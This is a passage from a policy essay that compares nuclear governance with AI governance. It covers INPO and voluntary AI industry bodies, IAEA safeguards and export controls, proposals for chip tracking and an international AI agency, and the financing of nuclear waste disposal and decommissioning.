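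The NRC plans to inspect power plants less often. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by the strength of the industry's safety culture, and he told Camacho that INPO examines plants far more intrusively than the NRC does. The two organisations work closely and jointly prepared the NRC's *Ninth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022). A regulator can reasonably spend less time on well-run plants, but INPO's grades can affect a stubborn company partly because the NRC might act on the same problems. If the NRC does less because INPO exists, INPO loses some influence, and the newest operators may have neither body watching them closely.

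### An INPO for AI

David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, proposed an AI version of INPO in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. In his view, one purpose of regulation is to learn about new risks and help companies avoid them, which he regards as INPO's job, and the other is to impose binding rules and penalties. He wants the biggest American AI companies to form a consortium for the first purpose and expand it to other countries later.

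AI developers meet only some of the conditions that helped INPO.

| Condition | American reactor owners | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A small group | 26 utilities in 2011 | About half a dozen companies |
| One company's accident hurts the rest | Three Mile Island brought new rules for every plant | Partly, but customers can move to a rival |
| Few secrets | Similar reactors from the same vendors | Training methods are among a company's most valuable assets |
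| Shared financial risk | A mutual insurer and a liability pool | No equivalent |
| A regulator that can stop work | The NRC | No American agency that licenses models |

Victor acknowledges several of these problems. He doubts that any AI incident so far has frightened companies enough, and he thinks the American government has lost much of its ability to threaten them with something worse. The aftermath of the Hugging Face breach supports his first point. California sued only OpenAI, which complained that the state had singled it out. Companies may see an accident as an opportunity as long as only a rival gets the blame.

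Borrowing staff from AI companies would also be difficult, because a researcher on loan could return knowing how a competitor trains its models. A reactor operator who spends 18 months at INPO returns with ideas about maintenance. Victor would instead hire engineers who worry about AI safety and, as INPO does with its permanent staff, pay them well. That would protect secrets better, but some of INPO's influence comes from staff on loan taking what they learned back to their own plants.

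Anonymity would be harder too. INPO can hide a plant's identity by removing its name from a report, because the incident might have happened at any of dozens of sites. With six developers, readers would often guess which company was involved.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already does for AI a small part of what INPO does for nuclear power. Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models, which is roughly comparable to INPO's fault reports. The founders did not give the Forum inspection teams or a yearly meeting where chief executives hear one another's grades, which are the parts of INPO that put pressure on bad performers.

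American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 2014 federal antitrust agencies said that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking the law, and reports of safety faults are fairly similar. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because customers could argue that rivals had conspired to keep better products off the market. Amodei wants AI companies to coordinate the pace of development, which INPO's members never had to do with electricity. Oil executives wanted legal assurances before they would join even a safety institute. AI companies would probably need a law that permits specific kinds of cooperation, and Congress should draft it narrowly, since large developers could use a shared safety standard to keep out small ones. Devanney makes a similar complaint about INPO, which he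 says the big utilities control.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it morally binding. A board committee could be useful, since Pate got results when he bypassed the executives of Philadelphia Electric and went to its directors. But he could also send his findings to the company's insurer and to a regulator that had already closed the plant. Under the accord, a board can legally ignore an auditor's warning that a model is dangerous.

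Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems. They would see more than a visiting auditor and have more time than the three METR and Redwood investigators who spent six days at OpenAI. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). Victor considers the idea close to INPO's work but thinks such evaluators would lack independence. The NRC's resident inspectors also work inside plants, but the government pays them and moves them regularly. They also have a legal right to be there, whereas a company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can ask them to leave.

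The six General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom were something like embedded evaluators. The company paid them and placed them on every shift. They reported misconduct that does not appear in Pate's account of INPO's four earlier visits, though some of it may have begun after the last visit. Their managers ignored them, and the sleeping stopped because the engineers could go to an agency with the power to close the plant. Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluators would need the same freedom to take a serious concern to the government without the company's permission, and Congress would have to give some agency the power to act on it.

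## International control: the IAEA, safeguards and export limits

INPO and the NRC can help keep a reactor safe if the government wants it to be safe, but they can't stop a government from using its civil plants to make a bomb. Other governments have to detect and stop that, and they began arguing about how within months of Hiroshima.

### From world ownership to national promises

In March 1946 the US State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, named after the diplomat Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, later the first chairman of the AEC. The report argued that inspection alone would fail. If countries could own enrichment plants, a government could lawfully collect everything it needed for a bomb and break its promise not to build one only at the last moment. The report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant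 itself. Countries and companies would keep only activities that could not lead to a bomb, such as work with small research reactors. Inspectors would have an easier job, because anyone else who enriched uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a state that seized those on its own soil would alert the others without gaining much of a lead.

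The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. The Baruch Plan added punishments for violators that no great power could veto in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it objected to losing its veto and to intrusive inspections. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. *Going Nuclear?*, by Backovsky and Bryson, attributes the failure to a Soviet veto, but the Soviet Union did not cast that veto until 1948, when the Security Council voted on the commission's work.

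Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tensions, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics for its failure. The order of the steps was probably enough to make it fail, because for some years only the United States would have had bombs, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop trying to build them.

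President Eisenhower offered a much smaller bargain in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Countries would get help with civil nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for weapons and let inspectors check. Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to draw attention away from the military uses of nuclear energy and to shape the new world order. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy as well as inspect it. The help could be dangerous. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States.

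The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, extended inspection from particular plants to whole countries. Five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, which use accounting, inspection and surveillance to check whether anyone has diverted it to weapons. In return, they got a right to civil nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. The Baruch Plan had offered the Soviet Union no comparable advantage.

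The NPT also forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment made specially to process it, to countries without bombs unless safeguards apply. After India's test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on detailed lists of the items covered and to restrict the most sensitive sales. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, so each of its 48 member governments has to enforce them through its own export licences. In 2008, under American pressure, the group exempted India from its main condition, although India had never signed the NPT.

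### How safeguards work

A country under a full safeguards agreement declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of every plant that handles it. The IAEA divides each plant into areas and chooses points where the operator must measure what goes in and out. The operator keeps accounts, which the government sends to the IAEA. About once a year the operator also takes stock of everything in each area, as a shop would. The inspectors then calculate

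material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If nobody has lost or taken anything, the answer should be zero apart from measurement errors. To check that nobody has falsified the figures, inspectors compare the operator's books with the government's reports, count containers, weigh a random selection and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals. If a container's seal is unbroken, they don't have to measure its contents again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, and if it is lost, inspectors have to take a new inventory.

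The IAEA measures losses of nuclear material in units called "significant quantities". One unit is 8 kilograms of plutonium, which the agency assumes is enough for a first bomb, or 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. In a large plant, the accounts alone are not nearly precise enough to show a loss of that size.

Take an invented reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, about as much as Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate. It starts the year with 300 kilograms, receives 8,000, ships 7,940 and finishes with 330. The balance is

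300 + 8,000 − 7,940 − 330 = 30 kilograms,

nearly enough for four bombs. But if the measurements are uncertain by 1% of the year's throughput, the error could be 80 kilograms, so the missing 30 may not be missing at all. Even a balance of exactly zero could not exclude a loss of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If the 1% is a standard deviation, the position is worse. An inspector who wants a 95% chance of detecting a theft, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, could rely on the balance only for thefts of about 260 kilograms or more.

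Taking stock every month would cut the throughput between checks to 667 kilograms and the 1% error to 6.7 kilograms, just under one significant quantity. But a thief could take a little each month, and if the same badly calibrated instrument caused every error, the twelve errors would add up to 80 kilograms. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, seals and their own instruments. In 2005 operators at Sellafield in Britain discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking for months and had spilled liquid containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium into a sealed room. Nobody had stolen any of it.

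If the IAEA cannot resolve a problem, its director general reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find a country in breach and refer it to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The IAEA can withdraw technical help, but it has no serious penalties of its own.

### What inspectors found, and what happened next

Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme that mostly did not use the material it had declared to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there and at other sites. The inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

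The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it must also declare their uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab dust for traces of past enrichment. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Inspectors did much better in Iraq the second time. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Backovsky and Bryson cite this as proof of the agency's independence from the United States, which invaded Iraq two weeks later.

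North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full safeguards until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but IAEA laboratories found signs in samples that it had done so several times. When the IAEA Board demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused. It froze its plutonium production in 1994 under a deal with the United States. After the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and, in 2006, tested a bomb. The inspectors had caught the false declaration within months, but other governments failed to stop the bomb over the next 13 years.

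South Africa is the best case for safeguards. It secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and disclosed the bombs in 1993. Inspectors compared its remaining enriched uranium with years of production records and found no sign that it was hiding more. They could do this because the government opened its records and let them visit any site they asked to see.

Export controls failed worst with private companies. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs home. Pakistan then bought parts from European firms, often legally, because the early control lists left out many components. From the late 1980s Khan's network sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Its suppliers included Swiss engineers, a trading company in Dubai and a Malaysian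 factory that made centrifuge parts for Libya. In October 2003 Western intelligence agencies intercepted a shipment of the parts, and Libya gave up its programme two months later. Inspectors applying safeguards could not have found the factory, because it handled no uranium. In 2004 the Security Council ordered all countries to control such exports, including those by private firms, but many still enforce the controls badly.

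#### Iran

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors later traced its centrifuges to Khan's network. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment and let in inspectors in return for the lifting of economic sanctions, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran signals willingness to halt stockpile expansion, Grossi says*. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran had stopped complying with it. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to IAEA figures reported in PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. It contained about 265 kilograms of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. That month, UN News (2025) reported that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, could not give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful.

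On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. A Cairo deal to resume inspections lasted until 20 November, when Iran told the agency that the deal was terminated (IAEA, 2026). Another war began in February 2026.

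In November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi told the Board on 18 November that Iran had sent no information about its declared material and plants, except for the Bushehr power station. Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions had been met. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports both statements. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

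The strikes of June 2025 set back Iran's enrichment, but they also ended the outside world's knowledge of its uranium stockpile, which the IAEA had been able to state to the nearest 100 grams. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the uranium enriched to 60% probably survived.

#### Has the system worked?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s; nine have them today. Backovsky and Bryson call the IAEA and the non-proliferation regime one of the most successful cases of international governance of a new technology. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, reprinted in Russian by Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, objects that people who use nuclear governance as a model for AI credit it with successes that experts still dispute. Many countries had other reasons not to build a bomb, such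 as American protection, American threats or the cost. Nobody can separate the effect of inspections from the effect of these other reasons, but a government has few better ways to reassure its neighbours than accepting inspections.

### Weaker rules for reactor safety

Governments accepted much less outside control over safety than over weapons. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they adopted in 1994 in response to Chernobyl, has no inspectors and no penalties. Every three years each member reports on its own plants, and the others send written questions and discuss the report at a meeting. The IAEA also sends safety experts to plants, but only when invited, and they have no more power over a plant than WANO's reviewers do.

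The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires members to keep the regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Japan was a member from the start, yet its regulator remained part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy until after the Fukushima accident. In 2015 Switzerland proposed adding a duty to upgrade old plants, but members could not reach consensus and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

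Governments have more reason to support inspections for nuclear weapons than strict safety rules, because a neighbour's bomb threatens them directly, while strict rules may close their own reactors. They will probably treat AI the same way, accepting inspection more readily to stop rivals than to check their own companies. The name "IAEA for AI" could describe a body that does either kind of inspection.

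### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield gives one of the more detailed proposals for an IAEA for AI. His International AI Agency would set common standards, check that countries followed them and help spread the benefits of AI. It is one of four institutions he proposes, along with the national licensing and allied AI project described earlier and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agreement would copy the NPT's export rule, with members selling large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found to comply.

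The agency would grow in stages. National AI institutes would first test models together and agree on methods, and governments would then align their rules at summits. Later the agency would check companies' published policies, monitor chips remotely and eventually inspect the largest data centres. Belfield notes that the IAEA took 13 years to settle its standard inspection agreement.

Belfield's chip controls begin with a registry of sales, which would at first need reports from only six companies. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible. Auditors could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip 8,000 kilometres farther away than its owner claims would answer at least 53 milliseconds late. Belfield gives the delay as a few microseconds, which is far too short. Chips could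 also be designed to need regular electronic permission to keep working, so smuggled ones would be useless.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in that they are separate objects with serial numbers, so the balance for a data centre has no measurement error. But it is much harder to say how many missing chips matter. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the usual threshold for stricter scrutiny. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training, would perform 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so about 32,000 such chips could reach the threshold in that time. If better software later produced the same model with a third of the computation, fewer than 11,000 would be enough, whereas no software improvement will reduce the plutonium a bomb needs by two-thirds. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers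 only a few models, but a model that was dangerous at the old threshold would still be dangerous and would cost less to train.

Inspectors can also tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it, while the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed chips that could run existing models but could not practically train new ones. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describe a pause of perhaps ten years in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, during which factories would make only chips of this kind. That would create something like the difference between reactor fuel and bomb material. Existing training chips would still need guarding, perhaps for longer than usual. Belfield thinks stockpiling chips is pointless because newer ones soon make them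 obsolete, but nobody would be making better training chips during such a pause.

Evidence from China supports both sides of the argument about chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but that Chinese models are only about six months behind. The article, which is sympathetic to slowing AI down, argues that China could not keep up without American help. If so, tighter controls might widen the gap. But China has apparently built models that are only slightly behind with far fewer chips, whereas a country with too little fissile material for one bomb cannot build a bomb at all.

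### Would rivals agree to it?

In two articles published in Just Security in November 2026, Martin and Kelly argue for an agreement between the United States and China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint in frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that limits on how companies develop and release models can be verified, reported and independently audited.

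Whether restraint is rational depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. Suppose a lead in AI is worth 10 to a country that races alone, and racing adds a 2% chance of a disaster in which that country would lose 1,000. The expected loss is 20, so the country does better to hold back if its rival does too. If the added chance is only 0.5%, the expected loss is 5 and the country does better to race. These numbers are invented, but the two governments could sincerely disagree about the real ones. And if one side expects the other to race in secret, it gains much less from holding back, so Martin and Kelly also need the claim about verification.

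Another possibility is to offer the weaker side benefits in return for restraint, as Atoms for Peace did. *The IAEA Solution*, a mathematical study of technology races, finds that a leader and a laggard can sometimes keep a pact without outside enforcement if the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of leading are high, however, the pact works only for certain gaps between the two. The leader would also have to share discoveries that are valuable to the laggard but don't help it build the forbidden technology, unlike the Canadian reactor that helped India build a nuclear bomb.

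#### Copying and hiding

Belfield accepts critics' point that a finished AI model is only a file, which a thief can copy without the owner losing anything, but replies that training one needs enormous, visible equipment. By 2030 the largest runs might need five gigawatts of electricity, which he compares to the demand of a city of a million people. This is a good answer as long as training stays that large, but it does not cover theft of the finished model. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Pakistan needed years of work and thousands of machines to use the drawings Khan stole, whereas somebody with a stolen model needs only enough computers to run it.

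Proving that nobody is training a forbidden model anywhere is also harder than checking a declared data centre. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year to check suspicious underground tremors and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal. An AI treaty might similarly cover huge data centres but leave out smaller or scattered ones because the parties could not agree how to inspect them.

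Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further and argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American law makes American companies comply. The Soviet Union similarly violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. But the risk of cheating is mainly an argument against treaties without verification, because safeguards exist to deal with governments that cheat.

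#### Enforcement

Detecting violations achieves little if nobody acts on them, as North Korea showed. Belfield's proposed agency would have a stronger threat than the IAEA has, because a country that broke the rules would stop receiving new chips and fall behind. But the threat works only against countries that buy their chips from others. It could not restrain the United States, where companies design the leading chips, and it would give China more reason to make its own. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and leave China out. That would make it more like CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies limited exports to the Soviet bloc, than like the IAEA, which the Soviet Union joined at the start.

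Aaron Scher goes much further in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that draws on research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He proposes an international ban on large-scale training and suggests that measures against violators could include sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure. A data centre is easier to destroy than uranium stored in a tunnel. But inspectors lost access after the strikes on Iran, and a government that expected an attack would have good reason to hide its next data centre and keep copies of its models elsewhere.

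#### No shared fear

Governments disagree about what they want to prevent. In the interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg and Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discuss how differently rich and developing countries see the risks of AI. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis.

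Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence. They may, but governments can read the same test result as a warning or as a reason to hurry. Hiroshima was a clear warning, yet the Soviet Union would not accept the Baruch Plan, and governments took more than a decade to set up even a weak IAEA. Röhrlich observes that they adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof ones. Governments can therefore start without agreeing on the whole danger, but a crisis will not guarantee a good treaty. Officials would need to have inspection methods ready beforehand.

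Fairness will be a problem no matter when an agreement starts. The NPT's division between countries with and without nuclear weapons still causes resentment, and Belfield expects large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to object to similar treatment. The division would be even more awkward in AI, because the most capable models, which most need checking, are in the countries that would write the rules.

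The United States faced a milder version of this complaint in the 1960s. West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose commercial secrets while American competitors escaped. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. Inspecting these plants could not stop either country from having a bomb, but it meant American and British companies could face the same intrusion as foreign ones. Washington could do the same for AI by offering to let foreign inspectors into a large American data centre before asking other countries to admit them.

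## Waste, clean-up and uranium mining: costs that outlast the operator

Even if a reactor never has an accident and its fuel is never used in a bomb, it leaves behind spent fuel, a contaminated building and, somewhere else, a disused uranium mine. Most of the costs of dealing with them come due after the plant has stopped earning money, and sometimes after its owner has gone out of business. Governments can make companies pay in advance, but somebody must then manage the money and do the work.

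### A tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour

American utilities originally expected reprocessing companies to take their spent fuel. By the late 1970s no commercial reprocessing plant was running, so Congress offered the utilities a bargain in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. They would pay the government a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. In return, the Department of Energy would start taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998 and bury it deep underground. A 1-gigawatt plant that runs 90% of the time owed

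1,000,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.9 × $0.001 = $7.9 million a year.

The utilities passed the fee on to their customers, who therefore paid for disposal as they used the electricity. But the fee was never adjusted for inflation, which had more than halved its value by 2014.

By September 2025 the utilities had paid $21.8 billion into the Nuclear Waste Fund, and interest and other gains had added $37.3 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. Taxpayers had contributed $3.8 billion for military waste. The department had spent $11.5 billion, including $7.5 billion on the first repository, leaving $51.4 billion.

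The department cannot spend this money unless Congress approves each withdrawal. The fund holds Treasury bonds, so the government has already borrowed the cash and used it for other things. In fiscal 2025 the fund gained about $1.9 billion, while the whole programme spent $22 million. For 2026 the department requested $12 million, mainly to guard and maintain an empty site in Nevada and oversee the fund, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025).

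### Yucca Mountain and the bill for delay

The empty site is Yucca Mountain. The department had narrowed nine possible sites to three, in Nevada, Texas and Washington State. In 1987 Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain, citing the high cost of studying all three, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics. Politics probably mattered too, since the Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington, while Nevada had only two representatives. Nevada's governor vetoed the choice in 2002, as the Act allowed, and Congress overrode him.

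The department applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application two years later, and the NRC suspended the hearings in 2011. The NRC's staff later found that the design met most of the safety requirements, although the department lacked some of the land and water rights. Nevada had raised hundreds of objections that no hearing settled. Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows for permanent disposal (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but it has no funding.

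In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Department of Energy could not keep collecting the nuclear waste fee from utilities without a usable estimate of what disposal would cost. The department had calculated that the Nuclear Waste Fund might end up anywhere from $2 trillion short to $4.9 trillion in surplus. The department stopped charging the fee in May 2014. Utilities had been paying about $750 million a year, so the fund has since received roughly $9 billion less than it would have if the fee had continued.

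The utilities also sued because the department had not taken their fuel, as their contracts required. By September 2025 the government had paid $12.2 billion in damages, including $1.1 billion in the previous year. The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) estimates that the government will have to pay another $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion. The government therefore expects total damages to be at least as large as the $51 billion it holds for a repository that it is not building.

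Taxpayers pay these damages through the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for claims against the government. A federal appeals court decided in 2002 that the department could not compensate the utilities out of their own fees. Claims continue, and in September 2026 another appeals court upheld an award of $145 million to the owners of three closed plants (Goldberg, 2026, *Fed. Circ. Backs Nuke Plants' Win In DOE Breach Case*). The department's estimate of future damages assumes that Congress will change the law and pay for a temporary federal storage site. If the government builds one, it could open by 2046, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion*.

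Workers have dismantled about 80% of the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, but 3.6 million pounds of spent fuel remain there in dry storage, according to 10News' *San Onofre nuclear waste removal gains momentum as states explore storage options*. The plant's owner says the fuel is safe, and the immediate danger from such storage is low. But Pendleton and colleagues point out that a town accepting a new reactor also accepts storage of its spent fuel.

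The federal government failed to keep its side of the 1982 bargain with the utilities, which kept theirs. It has shown that it can build a repository, however, because since 1999 it has been burying waste from the weapons programme in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico, where local leaders had lobbied for the project.

### Asking the neighbours first

In January 2026 the US Department of Energy invited states to volunteer as hosts for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine enrichment, reprocessing and waste disposal. Five states signed preliminary agreements in July, hoping for jobs and federal help, according to BNN Bloomberg's *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help* (2026). On 1 December the department chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma from the five to start drafting host agreements. No agreement is final, and Congress would first have to approve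 a new disposal site, according to KPCW's *Utah named in top 3 states for nuclear campus* (2026).

A governor can sign a state up without the consent of the community that would host the site. West Virginia also signed up, and its officials offered a quarry near Harpers Ferry. Residents and local officials found out only afterwards, and the governor withdrew the state after they objected, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse*. A state may want a campus but not the waste. Idaho is still negotiating, but its governor opposes burying spent fuel above the aquifer that supplies much of the state's water, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026).

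Finland asked its communities much earlier. Finnish law gives the host municipality a veto that parliament cannot override. Engineers studied four places in detail, and in January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear plant, voted 20 to 7 to host the repository. The country's two nuclear utilities jointly own Posiva, which is building the repository, so the state does not have to build it.

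In October 2026, the Finnish government granted the repository an operating licence, the first of its kind in the world. Posiva will seal the used fuel in copper and iron canisters, surround them with clay and place them in tunnels more than 400 metres down. The repository can hold 6,500 tonnes of fuel in about 3,300 canisters. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), the work should last until the 2120s, and the state becomes responsible for the fuel only after Posiva has closed the site.

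Finland's regulator, STUK, still has to inspect the repository before it opens, and Posiva has not given a date. STUK's review ran more than two years late, partly because Posiva had switched to a different clay. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* explains that the regulator wanted evidence of how the new clay would behave over tens of thousands of years.

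Finnish utilities also pay in advance, but the government recalculates each year how much they must have in a state fund to deal with the waste they have already produced. If the estimated cost rises, they pay more. They remain responsible until the repository closes, so they bear the cost of delay, which in the United States falls on the taxpayer.

Germany relied more on prepayment. Its utilities used to carry their waste liabilities on their balance sheets, and by the mid-2010s politicians feared that the companies might not survive long enough to pay. In July 2017 the four utilities transferred about €24 billion to a state fund, including a premium of roughly 35% that released them from any later shortfall. The state took over storage and disposal, but the companies still had to dismantle their plants and package the waste. A bankrupt utility can no longer leave its disposal costs unpaid,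 but taxpayers will pay if those costs exceed what the fund holds.

The German government still has no repository for this waste. In 1977 politicians picked a salt dome at Gorleben, and protesters fought the plan for decades before geologists ruled the site out in 2020. The law set a target of 2031 for choosing a new site, but officials now expect the choice to take until at least the 2040s.

The United States, Finland and Germany all collected money in advance, so prepayment does not explain why Finland is ahead. Finland differs in who builds the repository and whether the local community agreed to it. Agreement seems to matter more, because a government opened a repository near Carlsbad with local support. Finland also had an easier job, with five reactors and a host town used to nuclear power, and it has not yet buried any spent fuel.

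### Who pays to take a plant apart

Owners of American reactors must save for decommissioning, which means removing enough radioactive material for the NRC to end the licence. The money goes into a trust outside the company's control. Regulated utilities collect it from their customers, and other owners can pay in advance or provide guarantees. When Pacific Gas and Electric went bankrupt in 2001 and again in 2019, its creditors could not take the money in its reactors' trusts.

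The NRC calculates the minimum from a formula. For a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, with a heat output of *P* megawatts (up to 3,400), it is

$ million = (75 + 0.0088*P*) × (0.65*L* + 0.13*E* + 0.22*B*),

where *L*, *E* and *B* are the costs of labour, energy and waste burial as multiples of their 1986 levels. If labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial 12 times as much, a 3,400-megawatt reactor needs about $523 million. The formula leaves out storing spent fuel and demolishing clean buildings, so the full cost can be much higher.

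An owner doesn't need the whole sum at the start, because the NRC lets it assume that the trust will grow 2% a year faster than inflation. At that rate, $159 million becomes $523 million after 60 years. If the plant closes after 40 years, the trust will hold only $352 million. The owner can then delay the work while the trust grows, since the NRC allows 60 years to finish decommissioning, but the neighbours have to live beside a closed reactor in the meantime.

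When Vermont Yankee closed in 2014, its trust fund held a little over half of the $1.2 billion that its owner, Entergy, expected to need for dismantling and fuel storage. Entergy planned to wait decades before dismantling the plant, but in 2019 it sold the plant and the trust to NorthStar, a demolition company that promised to clear most of the site by 2030. Such sales can get the work done sooner, and a specialist has good reason to control costs. But if the money runs out, there is little to recover in court from a subsidiary that owns almost nothing except a closed reactor and its trust.

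In Britain, the state pays for decommissioning reactors if the fund set aside for it runs out. The government guaranteed the decommissioning of British Energy's reactors when it rescued the company, and by 2020 it had needed to add £5.1 billion to the fund. The estimated cost had roughly doubled since 2004, and most of the fund had been earning low interest in a government account.

#### Sellafield

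Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear clean-up, has no such fund. The site, on the Cumbrian coast, includes the Windscale plutonium works and the plants that later reprocessed fuel from civil reactors. In the 1950s and 1960s, workers tipped waste into ponds and silos with no plan for removing it. In 2024 the National Audit Office reported that the clean-up would cost an estimated £136 billion over a century. One silo is leaking about 2,100 litres of contaminated water into the ground each day.

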